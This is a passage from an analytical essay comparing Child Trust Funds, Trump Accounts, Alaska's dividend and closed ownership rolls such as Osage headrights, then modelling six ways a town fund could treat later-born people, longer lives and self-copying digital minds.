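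The UK government used its records of Child Benefit, a payment that most families already claimed, to find eligible children. It sent each family a voucher to open a Child Trust Fund, and if nobody used the voucher within a year, the tax authority opened the account itself. It did this for 1.7 million children, or 28% of the total, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). Just over half of those children came from low-income families. Opening accounts automatically therefore reached many of the children who would have gained most from the scheme and who would have missed out if their parents had had to apply.

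Family contributions were less equal. In the 2011–12 tax year, 27% of the accounts of children from higher-income families received extra money, averaging £342. Among children from low-income families, 11% of accounts received extra money, averaging £202. An evaluation in 2011 found that the scheme had raised savings for children whose families did not own a home, but found no significant effect across all children with an account.

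Many young adults have not collected the money. Yurday (2026), in *How to find a Child Trust Fund*, gives the tax authority's latest figures. About 3,784,000 accounts had matured by April 2026, and 827,000 of them (22%) remained unclaimed, down from 25% a year earlier. In June 2026 HM Treasury announced a taskforce to help trace more than £1.6 billion in unclaimed accounts, which it said were worth £2,200 on average.

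Children are least likely to find the accounts that the tax authority opened because their parents had not. According to Which?, the Share Foundation, a charity that manages accounts for children in care, calculated that the tax authority had opened 61% of the unclaimed accounts. If it also opened 28% of all matured accounts, nearly half of the matured accounts it opened are unclaimed, compared with about one in eight of those that parents opened.

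Some account holders know about the money but cannot withdraw it. The National Audit Office reported an official estimate that between 63,000 and 126,000 account holders would lack the mental capacity to manage their finances at 18. Their families generally need a court's permission to withdraw the money, and some have found the process slow and expensive. A yearly dividend that a parent can collect avoids this problem during childhood, although the parent can also spend it.

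### How the British scheme ended

Labour lost power in May 2010. The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, which wanted to reduce the deficit, cut the payments that August and ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011. Its replacement, the Junior ISA, is a tax-free account with no government deposit.

If three siblings were born in 2001, 2006 and 2012, the government opened an account only for the middle child. The eldest was born too early, despite still being a child when the scheme began in 2005, and the youngest was born too late. The financial gap is small compared with the one between Alaska Native siblings, but it is just as arbitrary.

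Children who already had accounts kept them. The coalition could stop paying for new accounts by changing the law, but taking back money that belonged to 6 million children would have been much harder. The promise of later payments to those children, however, was as easy to break as the promise of an Alaska dividend. The oldest turned seven in September 2009 and all government deposits had stopped by January 2011, so at most about one in six account holders was old enough to get the second payment.

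### Trump Accounts

President Trump signed the law creating Trump Accounts on 4 July 2025, and the accounts opened a year later (Datoc and Halaschak, 2026, *Trump Accounts officially launch one year after being signed into law*). The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Any citizen under 18 can have an account, but those born before 2025 do not get the deposit. In December 2025 the computer executive Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $250 each for 25 million children, most of them born too early for the government deposit.

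| | Child Trust Fund | Trump Account |
|---|---|---|
| First eligible birth date | 1 September 2002 | 1 January 2025 |
| Last eligible birth date | 2 January 2011 | 31 December 2028 |
| Usual government deposit | £250, or £500 for low-income families | $1,000 |
| If parents do nothing | Tax authority opened an account after a year | Child gets no deposit until someone signs up |
| Limit on added money | £9,000 a year now | $5,000 a year |
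| Earliest withdrawal | Age 18 | The year the child turns 18 |

The money goes into low-cost funds that track the stock market. A parent manages the account until the child turns 18, when most of the rules for an American retirement account begin to apply. Holders pay tax on the government's deposit and any growth when they withdraw it. Those under 59½ usually also pay a 10% penalty, with exceptions for uses such as college fees and a first home. A British account holder can withdraw the money tax-free at 18 and spend it on anything.

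If investments grew by 7% a year, the $1,000 would become about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. A family that also added $5,000 every year would have about $173,000. An equal deposit this small therefore does little to equalize what children have as adults.

Families put nearly $125 million into the accounts in the first five days, and 60% of the contributions were below $100 (Datoc, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*). By late July millions of children had been signed up, though some parents were still waiting for the $1,000. Some parents said they had heard it could take weeks, while the Treasury said most families waited a day or two (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Millions have signed up for Trump Accounts*).

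The British experience suggests that relying on parents to sign up will leave out poorer children more often than richer ones. Opening accounts automatically would solve that, but the government would still have to keep track of the holders until they grew up. The oldest children with the $1,000 deposit turn 18 in January 2043, so no one will know before then how many collect it.

Under the present law, only children born from 1 January 2025 through 31 December 2028 get the federal deposit. The first date had already passed when Congress set it, so no parent could time a birth to meet it, but parents know the last date years ahead. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh found that Australian parents delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify for a payment of A$3,000, which the government had announced for babies born from 1 July 2004. Some American parents whose babies are due in early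 January 2029 may ask a doctor to induce labor a few days early, as Mark Freeman said some Osage families did in 1907.

### Paying for children not yet born

A yearly dividend can continue for as long as its fund keeps its value and the legislature agrees to pay it. Alaska's constitution protects the principal from spending but not from inflation, so the legislature has to move some of the earnings into the principal to preserve its buying power. The fund earned $8.2 billion in its latest fiscal year, but none of it went into the principal for the second year in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The money stayed invested, but in the part of the fund that legislators can spend. At 3% inflation, principal with no additions loses almost 6% of its buying power in two years.

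The state now takes out about 5% of the fund's average value each year. If returns after inflation fall below that for long, and oil brings in little new money, people born in the 2050s will share a smaller fund. They depend on today's legislators to limit withdrawals, as the later beneficiaries of a family trust depend on its trustees.

Accounts at birth need new money for every new group of children. With about 3.6 million American births a year, deposits of $1,000 cost $3.6 billion annually, or $14.4 billion over the four years. That is a small sum for the federal government, but children born in 2029 will receive nothing unless Congress votes for it again. The last eligible birth date falls three weeks before the next president takes office. In Britain, a new government closed a scheme within eight months of taking office, though the scheme had cost only about £2 billion in total.

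Congress could pay for the deposits from a permanent fund instead. A fund of $72 billion that earned 5% a year after inflation could give $1,000, rising with prices, to each of 3.6 million babies every year. At 3%, the fund would need to be $120 billion. A later Congress could still redirect the income, as Alaska's legislature has done, but it would have to take money from an existing program for newborns instead of just letting the program expire. Mongolia has started to combine a public fund with personal accounts, though it credits the accounts every year, not only at birth.

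## The cases compared, with six rules applied to one fund

People born after the cut-off date usually had to rely on somebody reopening the roll, except under Alaska's dividend and the birth accounts. The table shows how long the reopening took, counted from that date.

| Case | Asset | Cut-off date | Sale and inheritance | Who could reopen the roll | Reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Tribes | Land and tribal funds | 1901–02, later 1905–06 | Inheritable; sale restricted at first | Congress | After 2 to 4 years, then never for later births |
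| Other reservation allotments | Land | When officials finished assigning land | Inheritable; sale restricted in trust | Congress | No |
| Osage headrights | Oil and gas income | 30 June 1907 | Inheritable; no sale by living owners | Congress | Vote after 97 years; income never |
| Menominee | Forest and mill | 17 June 1954 | Inheritable; sale restricted | Congress | After 19 years |
| Alaska regional corporations | Land and businesses | 18 December 1971 | Inheritable; no sale | Shareholders, from 1988 | Nine of twelve, after 18 to 54 years |
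| Russian vouchers | State companies | 1 September 1992 | Could be sold | Government | No; they expired within two years |
| Mongolian coal shares | Part of a state company | 31 March 2011, then 11 April 2012 | Inheritable; no open-market sale yet | Parliament or government | Once, after a year |
| Chinese farmland | Right to farm village land | The village's last division | Household keeps it and may rent it out | Central government; villages in special cases | Often before the freeze, rarely since |
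| Alaska's dividend | Income from an oil fund | 31 December each year | Neither | Nobody needs to | Every year |
| Child Trust Funds | Government deposits | 2 January 2011 | Holder can spend it at 18 | Parliament | No, in almost 16 years |
| Trump Accounts | Government deposits | 31 December 2028 | Holder can withdraw from 18, often with a penalty | Congress | Date not yet reached |

### Patterns across the cases

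Governments reopened rolls soonest when the property had not been fully divided or had paid little. Congress let in children of four of the Five Tribes within four years, and Mongolia added a year's babies before its coal shares had paid a dividend. Once people on a roll owned something valuable, those born later usually waited decades, and many are still waiting. The Menominee waited only 19 years, but their company was struggling and holders had little income to lose. This is the best-supported pattern in the table, but five of the cases that fit it are American and fall under the same constitutional protection of property, so they are weaker evidence about other countries than their number suggests.

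Reopening a roll also tended to create a new limit. Congress and Mongolia both chose later cut-off dates. Blair found in 2016 that Arctic Slope, Doyon and NANA required applicants to have a parent who was an original shareholder. The youngest original shareholders turn 55 in December 2026, so very few babies born now could meet that requirement.

The only evidence that the voting rule affects the outcome comes from Alaska. Three regional corporations admitted later-born people between 1990 and 1992, then none did for about 15 years. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Senate Report 109–112* (2005) called the requirement for a majority of all shares "unworkable". Congress eased it in March 2006 with *Public Law 109–179*, and Sealaska and Ahtna voted to admit later-born people within about two and a half years. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations*, the federal auditors' review forty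 years after the settlement, counted five corporations that had done so, and Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *BBNCs Journey to Descendant Enrollment* (2024) counted six. There are now nine. The easier vote probably helped, but the spread of shares by gift and inheritance may have helped too.

Some other patterns rest on two cases each. In Russia and on allotted reservations, people lost property by selling it. Osage and Australian parents seem to have timed births around a deadline, though the Osage evidence is one man's testimony. Alaska's dividend is the only case with several decades of yearly recounts, so its budget cuts may be due more to Alaska's dislike of taxes than to recounts.

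### One fund, six rules

The cases differ in too many ways to show what each rule does on its own, so this section applies six rules to one hypothetical fund. The fund serves a town of 80,000 people, all of whom live exactly 80 years. Ages are evenly spread, so 1,000 people are born and 1,000 die each year. The fund pays out $80 million a year, or $1,000 per person. If it earns 5% a year after inflation, it needs $1.6 billion, or $20,000 per person, to keep paying that amount forever.

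The table gives the percentage of the town receiving money and the payment to each recipient.

| Rule | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, lapsed shares go to survivors | 68.75%, $1,455 | 37.5%, $2,667 | Nobody |
| Closed and inheritable | 68.75%, $1,455 on average | 37.5%, $2,667 on average | 37.5%, $2,667 on average |
| Life-only shares reissued at birth | 100%, $1,000 | 100%, $1,000 | 100%, $1,000 |
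| Yearly recount | 100%, $1,000 | 100%, $1,000 | 100%, $1,000 |
| Lump sum at birth | 31.25% have had $80,000 | 62.5% have had $80,000 | 100% have had $80,000 |
| A fifth of income held back, the rest recounted | 100%, $1,026 | 100%, $1,316 | 100%, $1,773 |

**Closed, with lapsed shares going to survivors.** After t years, everybody younger than t is not on the roll. The fraction covered is 1 − t/80, and each survivor receives $1,000 divided by that fraction. After 25 years, 68.75% of people are covered, so 55,000 share $80 million. After 50 years, 30,000 people share it. After 79 years, the last 1,000 holders receive $80,000 each, and a year later no holders remain. Someone born just before the cut-off would collect about $397,000 over a lifetime, while someone born the next day would collect nothing.

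**Closed and inheritable.** Coverage depends on when people inherit. Suppose everyone has children at 30 and leaves them equal shares at 80, so children inherit at 50. For the first 50 years, every heir is already on the roll, so coverage falls exactly as it does when survivors take the lapsed shares. After that it stays at 37.5%, because only people aged 50 to 79 hold shares.

Family size determines how much each heir gets. In this example, a husband and wife have one share each, and all their children were born after the cut-off date. The children marry into families of the same size and have as many children as their parents did. For simplicity, the example leaves out anything the couple inherited.

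| Children per couple | Each child inherits | Each grandchild inherits |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 shares, $2,000 a year | 4 shares, $4,000 a year |
| Two | 1 share, $1,000 a year | 1 share, $1,000 a year |
| Four | 1/2 share, $500 a year | 1/4 share, $250 a year |

The town's population stays level if it has two one-child couples for every couple with four children. By the grandchildren's generation, the only child of only children has sixteen times the income of someone from the large family. Actual averages are higher than those in this table because most couples would also have inherited from parents on the roll.

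People probably inherit later than 50, on average. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Inheritances and inequality within generations* projects that Britons born in the 1980s will be 64, on average, when their last surviving parent dies, up from 58 for those born in the 1960s. If everybody in the town inherited at 64, only 20% would hold shares at any time, and they would receive an average of $5,000 a year each.

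The Osage came close to that figure. News On 6 (2004) reported that about 4,300 of a little over 20,000 Osages had a headright share, which is roughly 21% after 97 years. The match is partly coincidence, since the number of Osages had grown about ninefold and some headrights had left the tribe.

**Life-only shares reissued at birth.** Each year 1,000 holders die, their shares lapse, and the fund reissues those shares to the 1,000 babies born that year. After 25 years, the population consists of 55,000 original holders and 25,000 people born later. All 80,000 people have one share each, and a share still pays $1,000.

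**Yearly recount.** The fund divides $80 million equally among everyone alive, which is always 80,000 people. In this town, the result is the same as reissuing life-only shares. The two rules would give different results only if the number of births stopped matching the number of deaths.

**Lump sum at birth.** The year's $80 million goes to 1,000 babies, who get $80,000 each. Everyone alive at the start gets nothing, so coverage after t years is t/80, rising at the same rate as the closed roll's coverage falls. Each baby gets the same total as from 80 yearly payments, but sooner. If the money were invested at 3% a year after inflation and left untouched, it would grow to about $136,000 by age 18.

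**Part of the fund held back.** In this version, one of many possible, the fund keeps a fifth of its income each year and shares the rest equally among the living. With a 5% return, the fund grows by 1% a year, so payments start at $800 and each person gets $800 × 1.01^t after t years. Payments pass $1,000 after 23 years, and a person needs to collect for 45 years before their total exceeds what a plain recount would have paid.

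### Births that outnumber deaths

If the town instead has 1,100 births a year and everything else stays the same, its population reaches 85,000 after 50 years. Under a yearly recount, each person receives $941. A lump sum at birth falls to about $72,700. Under the closed roll, the 30,000 survivors still receive $2,667 each, but they make up only 35% of the town.

Reissuing life-only shares no longer covers everyone, because 1,000 shares lapse each year and 1,100 babies need one. After 50 years, 5,000 people have no share. The fund can make them wait, or it can create new shares and dilute the others, which brings every payment to $941, as a recount does. Some Native corporations limit dilution by approving a fixed number of new shares. Blair describes issues of 200,000 shares, enough for 2,000 people, after which the board and shareholders can review how the company is doing and decide whether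 to create more. Anyone who applies after the shares run out has to wait for that decision.

Under a recount, if the fund grows by a fraction g each year and the population by n, the payment after t years is $1,000 × ((1 + g)/(1 + n))^t, so it rises if the fund grows faster and falls if the population does. If the fund stayed level and the population grew by 1% a year, the payment would fall to $608 after 50 years. If the fund also grew by 1% a year, the payment would stay at $1,000. Holding back a fifth of the income would produce that 1% growth but lower the starting payment to $800. The payment would then stay at $800 indefinitely, and would exceed the payment under the plain recount from year 23.

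Many countries expect fewer births than deaths. Under a recount, a shrinking population raises everyone's payment. With life-only shares, the fund must either cancel spare shares for good, which also raises everyone's payment, or hold them in case births rise later.

### Much longer lives

Longer lives raise the headcount even if births stay the same. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares United Nations projections for 2050 with a scenario in which each country has Japan's death rates. In that scenario, China would have 1.413 billion people instead of 1.327 billion. A Chinese fund of fixed size that recounted its beneficiaries every year would then pay each person 6% less.

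*Long-term population projections* assumes that life expectancy eventually converges on 100 in every country. *Escape Velocity* considers a faster change, in which death rates fall so quickly that people's remaining life expectancy rises as they age. Suppose everyone in the town, including those already alive, will now live to 100, or to 160. Births stay at 1,000 a year and people still have children at 30. The table shows the results once the population has stopped growing.

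| Rule | Everyone lives to 100 | Everyone lives to 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, lapsed shares go to survivors | Last holders die after 100 years | Last holders die after 160 years |
| Closed and inheritable | People inherit at 70; 30% covered | People inherit at 130; 19% covered |
| Life-only shares reissued in order of birth | People wait until 20; 80% covered | People wait until 80; 50% covered |
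| Yearly recount | Everyone gets $800 | Everyone gets $500 |
| Lump sum at birth | $80,000 for 100 years | $80,000 for 160 years |
| A fifth of income held back | $1,731 after 100 years | $1,082 after 100 years |

The change does the most harm to the rule that reissues shares. If people live to 160, nobody dies for the first 80 years, so no shares lapse. A baby born in the first year receives a share at 80. Everyone born later also waits 80 years, because each year's lapsed shares go to people born 80 years earlier. The rule covered everyone in the original town only because deaths kept pace with births.

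Longer lives raise the share of the town that a closed roll covers, but they don't reduce the number of people it leaves out. With 160-year lives, the roll would cover 62% of the town after 50 years, compared with 37.5% with the shorter lifespan. Coverage rises only because original holders who would have died are still alive. The roll would leave out 50,000 people in both cases.

If nobody died, people born after the cut-off date would never receive anything under inheritance or reissue. A recount would include them, but unless the fund grew, each person's payment would keep falling, to $500 after 80 years and $100 after 720. A lump sum at birth would still give each baby $80,000, but they would have to live on that money or its earnings forever.

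### Beings that can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying digital minds could push an equal basic income below what a human needs to live. Paying according to need would not protect humans either, because the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

Suppose one resident of the original town makes 80,000 copies of themselves, which count as people and do not die. Under a yearly recount, everyone's payment halves to $500, and the resident and the copies together collect $40 million a year. Holding back a fifth of the income does not protect the other residents, because the copies also share the fund's savings.

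Life-only shares protect people who already have them but put newborns at a disadvantage. If the fund allots the year's 1,000 lapsed shares by lottery among 80,000 copies and 1,000 babies, each baby has about a 1.2% chance of getting one. Copies that win a share keep it permanently. The copies have no effect on shares under either closed rule.

A lump sum at birth falls from $80,000 to $988 in the year the copies appear. It is also open to abuse, because a digital mind can be deleted and immediately replaced with a newer version, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. A resident who ran a single copy and replaced it every day could claim for 365 births a year and collect about $21 million, even though the town would have only one extra inhabitant at any time. Deleting the copies might also seriously wrong them.

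Charging $20,000 per copy, the amount the fund holds per head, would keep the yearly payment at $1,000. Making 80,000 copies would then cost $1.6 billion. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar charge, in the form of a bond large enough to meet the new being's needs, or a quota of permits. They argue that people would accept such limits for humans too if anybody could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. The comparison matters to them because they think a mind's moral status should not depend on how it came into existence. On this view, a rule that keeps copies off the roll is easier to defend if it would also apply to humans who could reproduce as fast.

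The fund could also set aside a portion for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans, who might still find this at least 90% as good as having everything. Their estimate relies on digital minds making the world vastly richer. In the town, 0.01% of the present payout is $8,000 a year, or ten cents per person. The fund would have to grow 10,000-fold to bring the payment back to $1,000.

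### Who has to agree, and when

People who are not yet born cannot consent to a rule, so the adults alive at the start decide for them. Almost all of these adults would receive more from a closed roll than from a recount. A lump sum at birth gives them nothing, so parents would have to support it for the sake of children they had yet to have. Holding back a fifth of the income leaves everyone aged 36 or over with less in total than a recount would. They make up 44,000 of the town's 62,000 adults, or 71%, so this rule could pass only if many of them voted against their own financial interests.

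Reopening a closed roll costs each holder more the longer the town waits. Switching to a recount after 25 years would cut a survivor's payment by 31%, from $1,455 to $1,000, and switching after 50 years would cut it by 62.5%. But if every adult can vote, the number of voters who want the switch also grows. Later-born adults equal the holders in number in year 49, at 31,000 each, and outnumber them from year 50. If only holders can vote, as in the Native corporations, later-born adults never gain a voting majority.

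Later-born people in Alaska can still ask relatives to act for them. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for considering amendments and resolutions*, holders of a quarter of the votes can force a ballot on new shares even if the board objects, though they would still have to win it. The board may then send out a statement against the idea or propose its own alternative.

Inheritance makes reform harder, because people without shares may expect to inherit them. A 20-year-old who will inherit an average holding at 50 would collect $80,000 in total, compared with $60,000 if the town switched to a recount today. At 3% interest, the recount is still worth more in today's money, about $27,700 against $21,500, because its payments begin at once. But someone who expected to have at most one sibling might reasonably prefer to wait for the inheritance, while people from large families would have much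 less reason to.

The best time to make shares life-only is before anybody receives them, because the holders then accept them on those terms. Making inheritable shares life-only later would stop holders from leaving them to a child as they had planned, and in the United States it would probably require compensation. If the founding rules also promise each lapsed share to the next baby, no further vote is needed. Later-born people depend on the directors every time if the rules let directors decide whether to issue each share.

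A yearly recount doesn't need a vote on each newborn, but it does need continuing approval from whoever controls the money. Birth deposits also need that approval, though existing account holders lose nothing if it is refused.

Holders may agree to share some rights long before they agree to share income. The Osage bill that widened the vote but left headrights unchanged was introduced in July 2003 (Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, *Senate Report 108–343*, 2004) and became law less than 17 months later.

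Copies could upset any rule that depends on a majority. Once the copies could vote, the resident with 80,000 of them would control the town's elections and could reopen a closed roll. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making a creator and all the copies share one vote. They also consider designing new minds to support the rights of existing humans. Those minds would consent to the arrangement, but the people who benefit from it would have designed them to consent.
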